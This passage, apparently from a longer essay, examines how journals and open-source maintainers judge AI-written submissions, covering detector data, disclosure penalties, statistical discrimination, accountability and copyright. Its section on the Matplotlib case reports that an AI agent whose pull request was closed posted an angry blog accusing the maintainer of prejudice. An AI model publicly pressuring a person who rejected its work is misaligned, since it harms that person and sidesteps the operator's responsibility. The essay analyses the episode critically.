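Journals offer a better test, because editors usually don't know whether AI wrote a paper. In *More Versus Better* (2026), Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, all editors of the management journal *Organization Science*, used Pangram to score the abstracts of its submissions. They compared the scores with the journal's decisions on papers submitted between ChatGPT's release and February 2026.

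| Pangram's AI score | Papers | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The editors probably hadn't recognized the high-scoring papers as AI-written, so the higher rejection rates are good evidence that those papers were weaker. Some papers, especially in the top group, were still under review, but leaving them out raises that group's invitation rate only to 3.5%. Papers that scored between 15% and 30% did no worse than those that scored lower, so a rule against any detectable AI use would have caught papers as good as the rest.

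If the journal had sent every paper to reviewers, it would have reviewed about eight papers from the lowest group for each one it invited back, and about 31 from the highest group. Reviewing every paper in the highest group would be worthwhile only if finding one to invite back were worth about 31 reviews.

The table doesn't show that using AI made the papers worse. Teams based entirely in countries where English isn't the main language used AI more and had higher rejection rates. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated difference in desk rejection rates between papers with AI scores of zero and 100% from 27 percentage points to 19. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer had a significant effect, perhaps because weaker authors rely on AI more.

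An editor choosing what to read may not care whether AI made a paper weak. If weaker authors rely more on AI, a high AI score still predicts a weak paper, even if the paper would have been just as weak without AI. But the cause matters if the editor already knows the author's work, since the score may then add little. It also matters if good authors start using AI as heavily as weak ones, because the score would then stop predicting weakness. Gartenberg and colleagues oppose automatic desk rejection based on AI scores, partly because better models could change what the scores mean. They would use the scores to decide which papers need a closer look before going to reviewers.

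### When most contributors use AI

AI-written work can improve on average without any improvement in the models. In the earlier example of 1,000 submissions, 45 of the 300 AI-written papers are good, as are 280 of the 700 human-written ones. Suppose 500 typical human-written papers had been written with AI instead and were exactly as good. There would then be 800 AI-written papers, 245 of them good, which raises the rate from 15% to 31%, well above the threshold for reading them. By refusing AI-written work, the journal would have lost 14% of its good papers before this change and would lose 75% after it.

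Coding agent use on GitHub seems to be rising. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated that 15% to 19% of projects showed traces of coding agents in mid-October 2025. By 21 February 2026 the figure was 22% to 29%, according to *Agentic Much?* by Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), who searched 128,018 projects for signs such as agent instruction files and lines naming an agent as co-author. Their follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), put adoption at 72% to 76% among projects created after late August 2025.

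These percentages count a project as an adopter if it has even a single trace of agent use, so they aren't base rates for submissions. Many of the newer projects also build AI tools, and their developers are unusually likely to use such tools. But developers can turn off the traces that agents leave in commits, so the true figures may be higher.

Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for building terminal programs. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI in some way. The early AI fixes he saw in other people's copies of the project were fundamentally wrong, or hid a symptom without fixing the bug. Over the past year, he writes, AI fixes have improved to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark".

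Many patches still need work, and he now has Claude and ChatGPT review each one before he reads it line by line. They find design flaws that would take him hours to trace. Faster review also makes more submissions worth reading. If a review in the earlier example took half an hour instead of an hour, a submission would need only a 10% chance of being good to justify the time, so even AI-written work that was good 15% of the time would be worth reading.

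De Icaza has also been on the contributing side, where the Godot game engine project rejected a small fix of his, already tested in production, because he had disclosed that he used AI. The fix was one of 60 to 80 improvements his team had made to its own copy of Godot. The rejection gives him a reason to dislike rules based on a contribution's origin, and the 80% figure for pull requests involving AI is his own estimate for one library. But a maintainer in his position who skipped everything involving AI would be left with a fifth of the pull requests.

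Acceptance rates also go out of date for other reasons. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that merge rates for Claude, Copilot and Devin were higher in the fourth quarter than in the first, and suggests that developers had learned to use the agents better. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent requests that nobody had reviewed fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human requests. Most of the merge rates in the AIDev table date from before that drop.

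A gatekeeper who skips all flagged work won't notice when it improves. One remedy is to review a random sample of it, but the sample has to be fairly large. If 15% of flagged work is good, the share of good work in a sample of 100 will typically be within about four percentage points of that, which is close enough to notice a rise to 25%. With a sample of 20, the gatekeeper will often miss that rise.

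### Track record and tests as alternatives

If origin no longer separates good work from bad, a contributor's track record might. Qi and colleagues found that projects accepted 37% of performance fixes from an agent they had never seen before, and 70% once they had merged at least 20 of its requests. But some of this difference reflects the projects' attitudes, because an agent builds up a long record only where people are willing to merge its work. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent requests accepted 33% of the fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. A track record isn't always informative about people either. On Freelancer.com, workers' visible records explained very little of the variation in their ability.

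The presence of a test is weak evidence that a fix is good. Qi and colleagues found that projects accepted 55% of fixes that changed a test and 58% of those that didn't. Many of the tests couldn't have detected the problem. Copilot, for example, added one that required a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds, but the old, supposedly slow code took about 0.04 milliseconds. Of the 28 merged fixes whose tests ran on the old code, 17 had tests that passed there too. A useful test fails before the change and passes after it, and a maintainer can check that by running it on both versions.

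Judging the evidence by reading it is less reliable. Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, used a language model and fixed rules to assess whether 1,454 pairs of agent and human requests contained suitable evidence of testing. The agents' requests appeared to lack such evidence less often than the humans' did. But the method agreed with human judgments in only 4% to 60% of cases, depending on the kind of evidence, below the 80% the researchers had required. The two human raters also hardly agreed with each other.

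A maintainer may learn more from the code itself. Qi and colleagues studied 40 pairs of fixes. Both fixes in a pair came from the same agent and project, but maintainers had merged one and rejected the other. A language model that didn't know the outcomes picked the merged fix in 33 pairs. In 25 pairs, it judged that the rejected fix added more machinery, such as new caches and helper modules. A maintainer could often notice such additions in a five-minute look.

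## Fairness to authors, newcomers and reviewers

In an earlier example, a journal's best choice was to leave 277 flagged papers unread because only about 43 of them were good. The people who wrote the good papers got a worse result than their work deserved because of what others had sent. The policy may have been a sensible use of the editors' time and still have been unfair to those writers.

### Judging people by a group average

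Economists call this *statistical discrimination*, treating an individual according to the average of their group. *Statistical Discrimination* (Lever, 2016) gives the example of an employer who rejects women of childbearing age, expecting them to go on maternity leave eventually. Such an employer need not dislike women. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010), a survey, traces the theory to the economists Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow, who proposed different explanations.

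In Phelps's model, from 1972, an employer sees a test score that measures a worker's skill imperfectly. The best estimate of the worker's skill combines the score with the group's average:

estimated skill = *w* × score + (1 − *w*) × group average

The weight *w* equals σ²/(σ² + σₑ²), where σ² is the variance of skill within the group and σₑ² is the variance of the errors in the score. A more reliable score gets more weight.

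An editor might skim a human-written paper and an AI-written paper and give each 70 out of 100. If human-written papers average 60, AI-written papers average 40 and the weight on the editor's score, *w*, is 0.5, the editor should estimate the human paper's quality at 65 and the AI paper's at 55. With a cut-off of 60, the editor would accept only the human paper, despite having scored them equally. If a careful reading raised *w* to 0.9 and left both scores at 70, the estimates would be 69 and 67, and both papers would pass.

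Phelps also considered groups that are equally good on average but have scores of different reliability. This may fit AI-written papers, because fluent prose makes a quick reading less informative. If both groups average 50, and *w* is 0.75 for human papers and 0.25 for AI papers, a score of 80 gives an estimate of 72.5 for a human paper and 57.5 for an AI paper, while a score of 20 gives 27.5 and 42.5. The best AI-written papers lose and the worst gain. Authors who use AI also have less reason to work hard on a paper. In a later model by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz, people invest in their skills in proportion to *w*, so the AI users in this example would invest a third as much as other authors.

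Arrow showed in 1973 how identical groups could become different. Employers have to pay to find out whether a worker is skilled. If they expect few skilled workers in one group, its members have little reason to train, and the employers turn out to be right. Similarly, if maintainers barely look at anything labelled as AI-assisted, careful contributors gain nothing by testing such work and labelling it honestly. Some will stop labelling it, and the work that still carries the label will be worse. But quality doesn't depend only on what gatekeepers expect. The AI-assisted reports sent to curl improved because the tools did, even though its maintainers had good reason to expect slop.

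One reply is that people choose to use AI, whereas they don't choose their race or sex. An author who knows a journal's rule can comply with it. AI use is also part of how someone made the submission, so it may be directly relevant to the review.

Choice doesn't remove the objection entirely. Employers may lawfully refuse smokers or people from a particular neighbourhood, and Scholes (2014), in *You Are Not Worth the Risk*, notes that there is little wrong with this on existing philosophical accounts of discrimination. She argues that it may still degrade applicants and restrict their freedom. How much it restricts them presumably depends on how many employers do it. If one software project refuses AI work, a contributor still has plenty of others, but if a field has only a few journals and they all refuse it, a scholar has no journal in that field to publish it in.

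A rule against AI use is much easier to defend than a rule based on race or sex. The defence is weakest for people who could comply only with unreasonable difficulty, and for people who have complied but aren't believed.

### False accusations

Someone can suffer discrimination for a trait they don't have. *Discrimination*, Sangiuliano's encyclopedia entry on the philosophy of the subject, describes an employer who fires a worker in the false belief that the worker is a woman. An author whose own prose looks like a chatbot's is in a similar position, and following a rule on AI use doesn't protect them.

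The number of authors wrongly flagged depends heavily on the detector. Belshaw (2026) reports in *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles* that the education journal *Learning, Media and Technology* is on course to receive more than 2,000 manuscripts this year. If people wrote 2,000 manuscripts a year without AI, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 20 a year, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly flag one every five years.

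These errors affect some authors more than others. Some early detectors were far more likely to flag people writing in a second language, and an author whose style triggers a detector once will probably trigger it again. Belshaw expects early-career scholars and those from outside the English-speaking world to be the most likely to end up on a journal's blacklist. Readers also make accusations without using detectors. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of book reviews on Amazon, notes that readers can suspect any title there because they can't verify who wrote it.

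An accused author could offer dated drafts, an edit history or laboratory notes, or offer to explain the work in conversation. None of this is conclusive. A person can retype a model's output into a document that records every keystroke, and someone who wrote a paper in one sitting may have no drafts.

Such evidence can still help a lot. The weaker detector described earlier flagged 45 AI-written papers and about 48 human ones. If 80% of the human authors and 10% of those who submitted AI-written papers can produce convincing drafts, about nine in ten of those with drafts are innocent, but so are about ten of the 50 or so without them. An editor could reasonably clear an author who has drafts, but shouldn't treat a lack of drafts as proof of AI authorship.

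Authors can answer an accusation only if someone tells them about it and shows them the evidence, such as the passages a detector flagged. A fair appeal needs a different person to decide it, since the editor who made the accusation has already formed a view. This process would be excessive for a closed pull request, which the contributor can send elsewhere. But it seems a journal should provide at least this much to someone it intends to blacklist or report to their university.

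Gatekeepers can reply that appeals take up the same scarce hours, and that a chatbot can write an appeal as easily as a paper. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 code reviewers in 31 countries, suggests an approach that takes less time, called "recoverable access". A maintainer may close a request with a standard message if it explains what is missing and how to proceed. Some of the reviewers already send one that asks for tests, a link to the relevant issue and confirmation that the contributor understands the change. Such a message doesn't accuse anyone of using AI, so the contributor doesn't have to prove innocence.

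### The same work under an AI label

Disclosure can also harm an author whose honesty nobody doubts. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested whether people trust someone less after learning that they used AI. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, they ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and trust fell consistently across tasks ranging from data analysis to creative writing. It fell even when the person had used AI only for proofreading.

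People can trust a person less without thinking less of their work. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, measured both among 1,026 engineers at a large technology company. Each engineer reviewed the same Python code and was told that a man or a woman had written it, with or without AI. The table shows how much the author's competence rating fell when engineers were told the author had used AI, as reported by Çıtak (2025) in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*. Ratings used an 11-point scale, and the effect size *d* is the fall in standard deviations.

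| Comparison | Fall in competence rating | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewers and authors | 0.62 (from 6.80 to 6.18) | 0.31 |
| Male author | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Female author | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Male reviewer who did not use the company's AI tool, female author | 1.79 | 0.89 |

The rating of the code itself fell from 7.02 to 6.90, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. Reviewers who used the company's AI tool didn't penalise its use at all. One of the researchers told HR Reporter, in *‘Competence penalty’*, that men's ratings had stayed the same, which doesn't match the smaller fall shown in the table.

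Part of this penalty may be reasonable, because if a model wrote much of the code, the code is weaker evidence of the author's skill. But this doesn't explain why women lost twice as much as men. Reviewers credited women with a slightly smaller share of the AI-assisted work (35% against 40%), but the gap in competence ratings remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

The difference between men and women may not hold in other settings. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated advertisements for fictitious family doctors. Doctors who said they used AI seemed less warm and less competent than those who said they never used it, largely regardless of the doctor's demographics.

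The penalty may also fade as AI use becomes normal. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code. Of these engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code themselves. The researchers randomly varied whether a sentence said the author had used AI, and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer. The AI label lowered competence ratings by only 0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.06). This interval rules out a penalty as large as the one in the earlier study.

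Butler and colleagues didn't check whether each reviewer had noticed the sentence, and those who missed it couldn't have been biased by it. Some reviewers clearly did notice, since their written feedback mentioned AI more often when the sentence did. The sentence also described AI as an assistant to a named colleague, and a volunteer reviewing a stranger's agent-written code may react differently.

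Reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues were more willing to accept human-written changes without further explanation than AI-written ones. Among changes that had passed the automated tests, 85% would accept a documentation update written by a human, and 67% one written by AI. For refactoring, which reorganises code without intending to change what it does, the figures were 52% and 20%. The effect of authorship alone is probably smaller than these gaps, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation.

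Some journals and conferences now use AI reviewers, which can have the same bias. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that requires a statement of AI use, and replaced only that statement. Six AI systems reviewed the versions. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to the ratings compared with stating that no AI had been used. A statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments lowered the ratings from three of the systems, by 0.11 to 0.48 points on a 0–10 scale. A statement that AI had done everything lowered the ratings from all six.

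Even a small penalty can get a paper near the cut-off rejected. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer makes the decisions and one author admits to using an agent. Among papers that would otherwise have been accepted, the admission raised the rejection rate under the three stricter systems by 8 to 18 percentage points more than a second review alone would have. The researchers know of no test of whether such an admission changes human reviewers' ratings.

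A penalty for disclosure gives authors a reason to conceal their use of AI. If *D* is what an author loses by disclosing, *E* what they lose if someone exposes them and *q* the chance of exposure, concealment pays when

*qE* < *D*.

Schilke and Reimann's experiments suggest that exposure damages trust more than disclosure does, so *E* is larger than *D*. But even if exposure harms an author five times as much as disclosure, hiding AI use still does less harm on average when the chance of exposure is below 20%. Authors seem to see this incentive, since Belshaw cites an Oxford University Press study in which almost half of them thought that disclosing AI use would count against them. Leysen and colleagues cite an estimate by He and Bu that in early 2025 about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

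A journal could discourage concealment by punishing it more severely, but this would also make each false accusation more harmful. Leysen and colleagues suggest collecting the statements without showing them to the AI reviewer, which lowers *D* instead and still lets the editor consult a statement if a problem comes up. The wording may also matter, since *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that not every disclosure of AI use in news writing reduced readers' trust.

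### People with no record

If a project can't easily tell who used AI, it may prefer contributors with old accounts or previously accepted work. An honest beginner has neither, and can't build a record in projects that demand one first.

A project that shuts out casual contributors loses little code at first. Rahman and colleagues cite research on popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors made up 49% of contributors but produced only 1.7% of commits. The loss comes later, because some of those people would have stayed. In other research they cite, about 30% of surveyed contributors whose pull requests had been rejected said the experience had discouraged them.

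Reviewers claim not to care much about reputation. When asked what would make a newcomer's AI-written request credible, 82% of surveyed reviewers gave great weight to a professional response to initial feedback, and 81% to evidence of testing. Only 23% gave great weight to an active GitHub profile. This is encouraging for newcomers, who can test a change and answer questions on their first day.

In practice, reviewers may not judge code by its content alone. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, the same code got lower ratings for quality, readability and security when its author had a junior job title than when the author had a senior one. The junior author's competence rating was also 0.18 standard deviations lower. Butler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which every participant looked at the contributor's picture, though only 2% said they had.

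Maintainers can reply that a stranger's first request is more likely to waste their time. That justifies asking more of the request, but it doesn't justify a minimum account age, which shuts out an eager student with a new account but not a spammer who is willing to wait. In the survey, 56% of reviewers favoured asking a newcomer suspected of sending unconsidered AI work to demonstrate understanding before the review, which a beginner who has learned something from the task can do.

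### Translation and disability

A rule can disadvantage a group without mentioning it. Sangiuliano's example of this *indirect discrimination* is an employer who hires only people with a high school diploma, in a place where fewer Black people than white people have one. A ban on AI-written text likewise applies to everyone but affects some people more. A native English speaker loses a convenience, while a chemist who writes in Portuguese may have to pay a translator or give up on English-language journals. A programmer who can't type for long may depend on dictating changes to an AI agent and checking the result.

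If these uses are exempt, as translation is at Matplotlib, the gatekeeper has to take people's word for why they used AI or ask about their health. The gatekeeper can avoid both problems by asking what the contributor has checked, because the programmer can test a dictated change as thoroughly as a typed one. If the rule also requires authors to answer questions, the chemist should be able to use a translator for the answers.

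Even with an exemption, a duty to disclose could disadvantage these authors. The AI reviewers in Leysen and colleagues' study ignored help with writing, but the people in Schilke and Reimann's experiments trusted someone less for using AI to proofread. An author who uses AI only to correct grammar may therefore lose trust by disclosing a use that the journal allows.

### What reviewers can refuse

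Volunteers don't owe strangers their time, so a maintainer may close a project to all outside contributions without wronging anyone who wanted to contribute. The curl project did this with vulnerability reports for a month. Many reviewers see their work as an exchange and explain more to people who have visibly made an effort. One told Rahman and colleagues that some contributors seemed to treat the reviewer as "a human debugger to clean up after their bot".

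Maintainers have the right to refuse all contributions, but that doesn't make every selective refusal fair. A maintainer who invites contributions and then ignores those from women treats them badly, even though nobody was entitled to the maintainer's time. Refusing work because it takes a lot of effort to check is easier to justify, and the respondents mostly objected to AI-written requests for that reason. A smaller group thought that reviewers should apply the same standard whatever tools the contributor had used.

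Careful authors also lose when nobody screens submissions. Suppose a team can review 20 submissions a week and receives 20 careful ones and 60 careless ones. If it picks at random, it will review only about five of the careful ones. If a filter first removes 50 of the careless submissions and, by mistake, two of the careful ones, the team will review about 13 of the careful ones. Careful authors as a group are much better off with the filter, but random choice gives each of them the same chance, whereas the filter may reject the same two people every week. Reviewing a few rejected submissions at random would give those two some chance.

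### Publishers' incentives

Belshaw complains that editors punish authors for a problem that publishers profit from. He was responding to an editorial in *Learning, Media and Technology* by Ben Williamson and his co-editors. The journal received about 300 manuscripts five years ago and about 1,300 last year. The editors wrote that their publisher was "very content with the increase in copy". They also acknowledged the pressure on academics to publish, but almost all their remedies, such as AI declarations, bans and blacklists, applied to individual authors.

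Belshaw argues that such policing relieves editors just enough to reduce the pressure for deeper change. Universities still reward long lists of publications, so the manuscripts keep coming. Stricter rules also make authors less willing to disclose AI use, which leads editors to call for even stricter rules.

He is right that the benefits and burdens fall on different people. A publisher that gains from more manuscripts could pay for staff to screen them and hear appeals, instead of leaving that work to mostly unpaid editors. But an author who sends out a dozen careless papers a year is still responsible for them, and those papers make other authors wait longer. Editors can't change how universities promote people, and Belshaw accepts that editors have to use the means they have.

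### The agent's charge of prejudice

The Matplotlib agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice. On Sangiuliano's basic definition, discrimination disadvantages a victim because of a trait the victim has. Shambaugh closed the agent's request on learning that an AI agent had sent it, so the request did fail because of a trait, but it is much less clear whether this disadvantaged a victim.

The refusal could wrong the agent only if the agent had interests of its own that the refusal could set back. It might have such interests if it could suffer, or if failing to achieve its aims was bad for it and not only for its operator. An angry blog post is poor evidence of either, because a language model can write one in the style of the many angry posts people have written. The agent was also following standing instructions to open pull requests and blog about them.

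Having interests would not be enough to show that the agent was wronged. A human expert has interests too, and Shambaugh would not have wronged an expert by reserving an easy task for beginners. The agent would also need a claim to equal consideration for that particular task, and a project can have good reasons for reserving a task that are unrelated to contempt for those it excludes.

In its slogan, the agent claimed that prejudice was "hurting matplotlib", not that the refusal had hurt the agent itself. Prejudice could hurt the project even if the agent had no interests, because users go without a good repair when a maintainer refuses it unread. In this case users lost nothing, since the maintainers later decided that the speed gain wasn't worth having.

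A refusal can also be unfair to the person behind a submission. A developer who spent a week directing an agent and testing its work would have a fair complaint if a project that allowed such work closed the pull request unread. The Matplotlib agent's operator had a weaker complaint, because they left the agent to answer the maintainers by itself and later came forward only anonymously.

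## Reasons to care who made good work

A software maintainer may know that a change is correct and useful and still want to know who sent it. If the change breaks something next year, someone will have to repair it. The sender may have had no right to offer the code, or the maintainer may have hoped to train a future colleague. Mathematicians also worry that a correct AI proof may leave nobody understanding the subject any better. Some of these concerns are reasons to refuse AI work, while others only require a person to take responsibility for it.

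### Answering for mistakes

Reviewers accept plenty of papers that later turn out to contain errors. Someone then has to answer questions about the data and correct the paper or retract it (withdraw it publicly). Journals build this duty into their definition of an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many medical journals follow, sets four conditions that every author must meet:

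1. contributing substantially to the design of the study, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting its data
2. drafting the paper or revising it critically
3. approving the final version
4. agreeing to be accountable for the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity

An AI agent may do more of the research and writing than most human co-authors. It can also generate text approving the manuscript and accepting responsibility for it, but nobody could hold it responsible. It has no job or reputation to lose, and its developer may have retired the model before anyone finds a mistake. The ICMJE therefore tells journals not to list chatbots as authors.

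The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, likewise concluded that AI tools "cannot take responsibility" for a paper, and most publishers follow its position, according to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). COPE adds that a tool is not a legal entity, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or agree to a licence. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that carry out research independently. He argues that scientists who use these agents must oversee them, disclose what they did and answer questions about the results.

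This reasoning determines whose name can go on a paper, but it doesn't rule out publishing AI-generated work if a person will answer for it. Scientific American describes a paper in which two researchers, Ananth and Sahai, state that a model produced the construction and the main ideas of the proof. They refined and checked the work and take responsibility for its claims, so a reader who finds a gap in the proof knows whom to ask.

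The ICMJE's conditions for authorship don't fit such cases well. Suppose an agent designs a study and analyses the data, and a doctor then checks everything. The agent can't be accountable, and the doctor may not have contributed enough to the design or analysis, so on a strict reading the paper has no author. *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* (Bjerre, 2026) avoids this problem by defining the author as the person who can answer for the text. Bjerre was responding to Denmark's culture minister, who had said that an entrepreneur who used AI on his autobiography had not written it himself. Bjerre's definition seems too generous, though. A politician may be able to answer for every sentence of a ghostwritten memoir, but most people would say the ghostwriter wrote it. A journal can require someone to answer for a paper without deciding whether that person is its author.

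Knowing who submitted a contribution isn't much use unless that person understands the work. If contributors can only paste a maintainer's questions into a chatbot and paste back the replies, the maintainer might as well question the chatbot directly. Accountability is therefore a good reason to refuse autonomous submissions that nobody takes responsibility for, but not AI-generated code from a programmer who can explain and repair it. That programmer may disappear after a month, as any volunteer may.

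### The right to submit code

An open-source licence gives everyone permission to copy and change a program, but a project can pass on only the permissions its contributors were able to give. In 2003 a company called SCO sued IBM, alleging that IBM had put SCO's code into Linux. The next year, Linux's developers introduced the *Developer Certificate of Origin*, a short statement about a contributor's right to submit a change. Contributors agree to it by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with their name. In doing so, they certify that at least one of these is true:

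- They created the contribution, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- To the best of their knowledge, it builds on earlier work whose open-source licence allows them to submit it.
- Someone who certified one of these things gave it to them, and they haven't changed it.

Code that a model wrote from a short prompt doesn't clearly fit any of these. The contributor may not have created it in a sense that copyright law recognises. If the model reproduced part of a program from its training data, the contributor probably doesn't know which program it was or what its licence allows. The model can't certify anything either, because it isn't a person.

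US law is clearest about work made by AI alone. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture that his AI system had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused and an appeals court upheld the refusal, as Bomboy (2026) recounts in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. That left the refusal in place, but the Court could still take up the question in another case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026).

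Most AI-written pull requests involve a person to some extent. The Copyright Office concluded in guidance from January 2025 that writing prompts doesn't generally make someone the author of the output. People can own the parts they wrote, their creative changes to the output and their creative arrangement of it. A programmer who heavily rewrites a model's draft may therefore own some of the result, while one who submits the draft untouched probably owns none of it.

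A project can use code that nobody owns, because anyone may, but it can't enforce its licence on that code. The GPL, which Linux uses, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code, and Linux's developers couldn't insist on this for parts that have no owner. A project whose licence lets people do almost anything with its code would lose very little.

The bigger danger is that the model has copied code that somebody does own. The owner could demand its removal years later, when much of the project depends on it. This worried three projects in particular:

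- NetBSD, an operating system, told its developers in 2024 to presume that model-written code was "tainted" and to add it only with written approval from the project's core team. Companies can build closed products from NetBSD, and copied GPL code could oblige them to publish their own.
- Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-assisted contributions the same year. Its council cited copyright, along with doubts about quality and the ethics of the AI industry.
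- QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, requires the Developer Certificate of Origin. Its developers reasoned that contributors couldn't honestly sign it for AI output while the legal status of that output remained unsettled.

Linux's developers use the same certificate but came to the opposite conclusion. As *Open Source Projects Are Starting to Reject AI Code* (2026) explains, they let contributors use any AI assistant, but only a person may sign the certificate. The signer takes responsibility for the code's copyright status as well as its quality.

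A signature shows who is responsible for a contribution, but QEMU's developers are right that it can't make copied code legal and that the signer can't search everything the model trained on. However, people also reproduce code they half remember from an old job, and projects have lived with that risk for decades. The extra risk from AI depends heavily on how large the contribution is. Copyright protects how a program is written, not what it does, and there may be only one or two sensible ways to write a small fix. The Matplotlib agent's request replaced nine uses of one function, so there was hardly anything to copy. A generated module of 10,000 lines could contain far more copied code. Licensing is therefore a reasonable ground for a project that couldn't survive a legal dispute to refuse large AI contributions, but a weak ground for refusing every line. Better models won't necessarily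 remove the risk, since a model can write excellent code that belongs to someone else.

### Contributor poker

The programming language Zig has one of the strictest bans on AI contributions. Loris Cro, who manages community relations at the foundation that develops Zig, defends the ban without claiming that AI always writes bad code. In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, Cro (2026) notes that a maintainer could often make a change faster than coach a newcomer through it. Zig's maintainers coach newcomers anyway, because most of a contributor's value comes later. Frank Denis, for example, later did work on Zig's cryptography library that Cro considers invaluable. Cro compares this approach to the poker player's advice to "play the person, not the cards", because the project is betting on the contributor and not just on the first pull request.

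Suppose coaching a newcomer through a change takes a team four hours longer than making the change itself. If one newcomer in ten stays, and each one who stays later saves the team 100 hours, then coaching a newcomer saves ten hours on average. That makes it worthwhile even though nine in ten leave. If only one AI user in 50 stays, coaching an AI user saves two hours on average, which is less than the four extra hours it takes.

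The team might sensibly turn AI users away even if one in 20 stayed. Four hours spent coaching an AI user would bring in five hours on average, but the same four hours spent on another newcomer would bring in ten. Cro relies on a similar comparison. He concedes that a valuable contributor could in theory use a language model, but thinks betting on such people is irrational while a "huge pool of other contributors" is waiting. Zig already receives more pull requests than its team can handle, and some good ones have gone unreviewed for a long time.

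Cro bases his claim that AI users are bad bets on what the team has seen. Many of their pull requests didn't compile, and some first pull requests were 10,000 lines long. Others looked fine until the maintainers asked questions and the contributor passed on a model's mistaken answers. Cro gives no figures, and his sample probably misses people who used a model carefully, understood the code and answered questions well, because the team would have counted them among the good human bets.

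The argument also doesn't support everything Zig prohibits. Zig bans even using a model for translation or brainstorming, but a programmer who understands the code and needs help with English is as good a long-term prospect as a native speaker.

Reserving easy issues for beginners is a better use of the same idea. Shambaugh's issue was worth more to Matplotlib as an exercise for newcomers than for the speedup. A perfect patch from an agent or an expert would have taken that exercise away from them. This is the clearest case for refusing good AI work, because it holds however good the models become, but it covers only the tasks a project has set aside for teaching.

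### Whether open source still teaches beginners

Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion and other data-processing software. He used to prioritize new contributors, for much the same reasons as Cro, because his projects needed more programmers and teaching people was an investment in the community. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) announced in October that he was changing this policy. AI now generates far more code than his projects can review, and newcomers' requests take up so much of his time that established contributors often wait weeks for an answer.

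Lamb now plans to favour requests from people who use the software. He argues that users know which changes would be useful, can evaluate what their agent produces and have a reason to keep working until the change is right. He will also give priority to past contributors, to requests that other contributors have approved, and to GitHub accounts that are over a year old and have a reasonable history. He doesn't propose to refuse AI-written code, so an AI-written fix from someone whose business depends on DataFusion could take priority over a handwritten one from a stranger.

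He also doubts that beginners lose much. AI tools have made programming easier to learn, and feedback from an overworked maintainer arrives later than feedback from these tools and is probably less helpful. He calls open source "much less valuable" than it used to be as a way to learn software engineering. If he is right, there is less reason to reserve easy issues for beginners.

Lamb is probably right about learning a language or a framework. It is harder to use a chatbot to learn how a project's maintainers make decisions, or to earn their trust. Projects also need people to replace the maintainers who leave. Lamb acknowledges that newcomers will struggle to build a record if maintainers favour those who already have one, but he is confident that motivated people will find a way. His only evidence is his own experience. His preference for users seems easier to defend than his preference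 for old accounts, since a new user can show on the first day that they have a real problem to solve.

### Skilled AI users and one-time fixes

Cro's argument is about strangers. A team that has worked with someone for years knows how well that person explains and repairs code, and it learns almost nothing more from the average quality of AI users. If such a contributor starts using a model and the work stays good, the poker argument supports keeping them.

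One reply is that people understand code less well when they haven't written it. In a discussion on Ziggit, a forum for Zig programmers, also titled *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026), one user reported from experience that something is always lost when an AI does the writing. If that happens to a trusted contributor, they become less useful later. But the maintainers can check for this directly by noticing whether the contributor's answers get worse.

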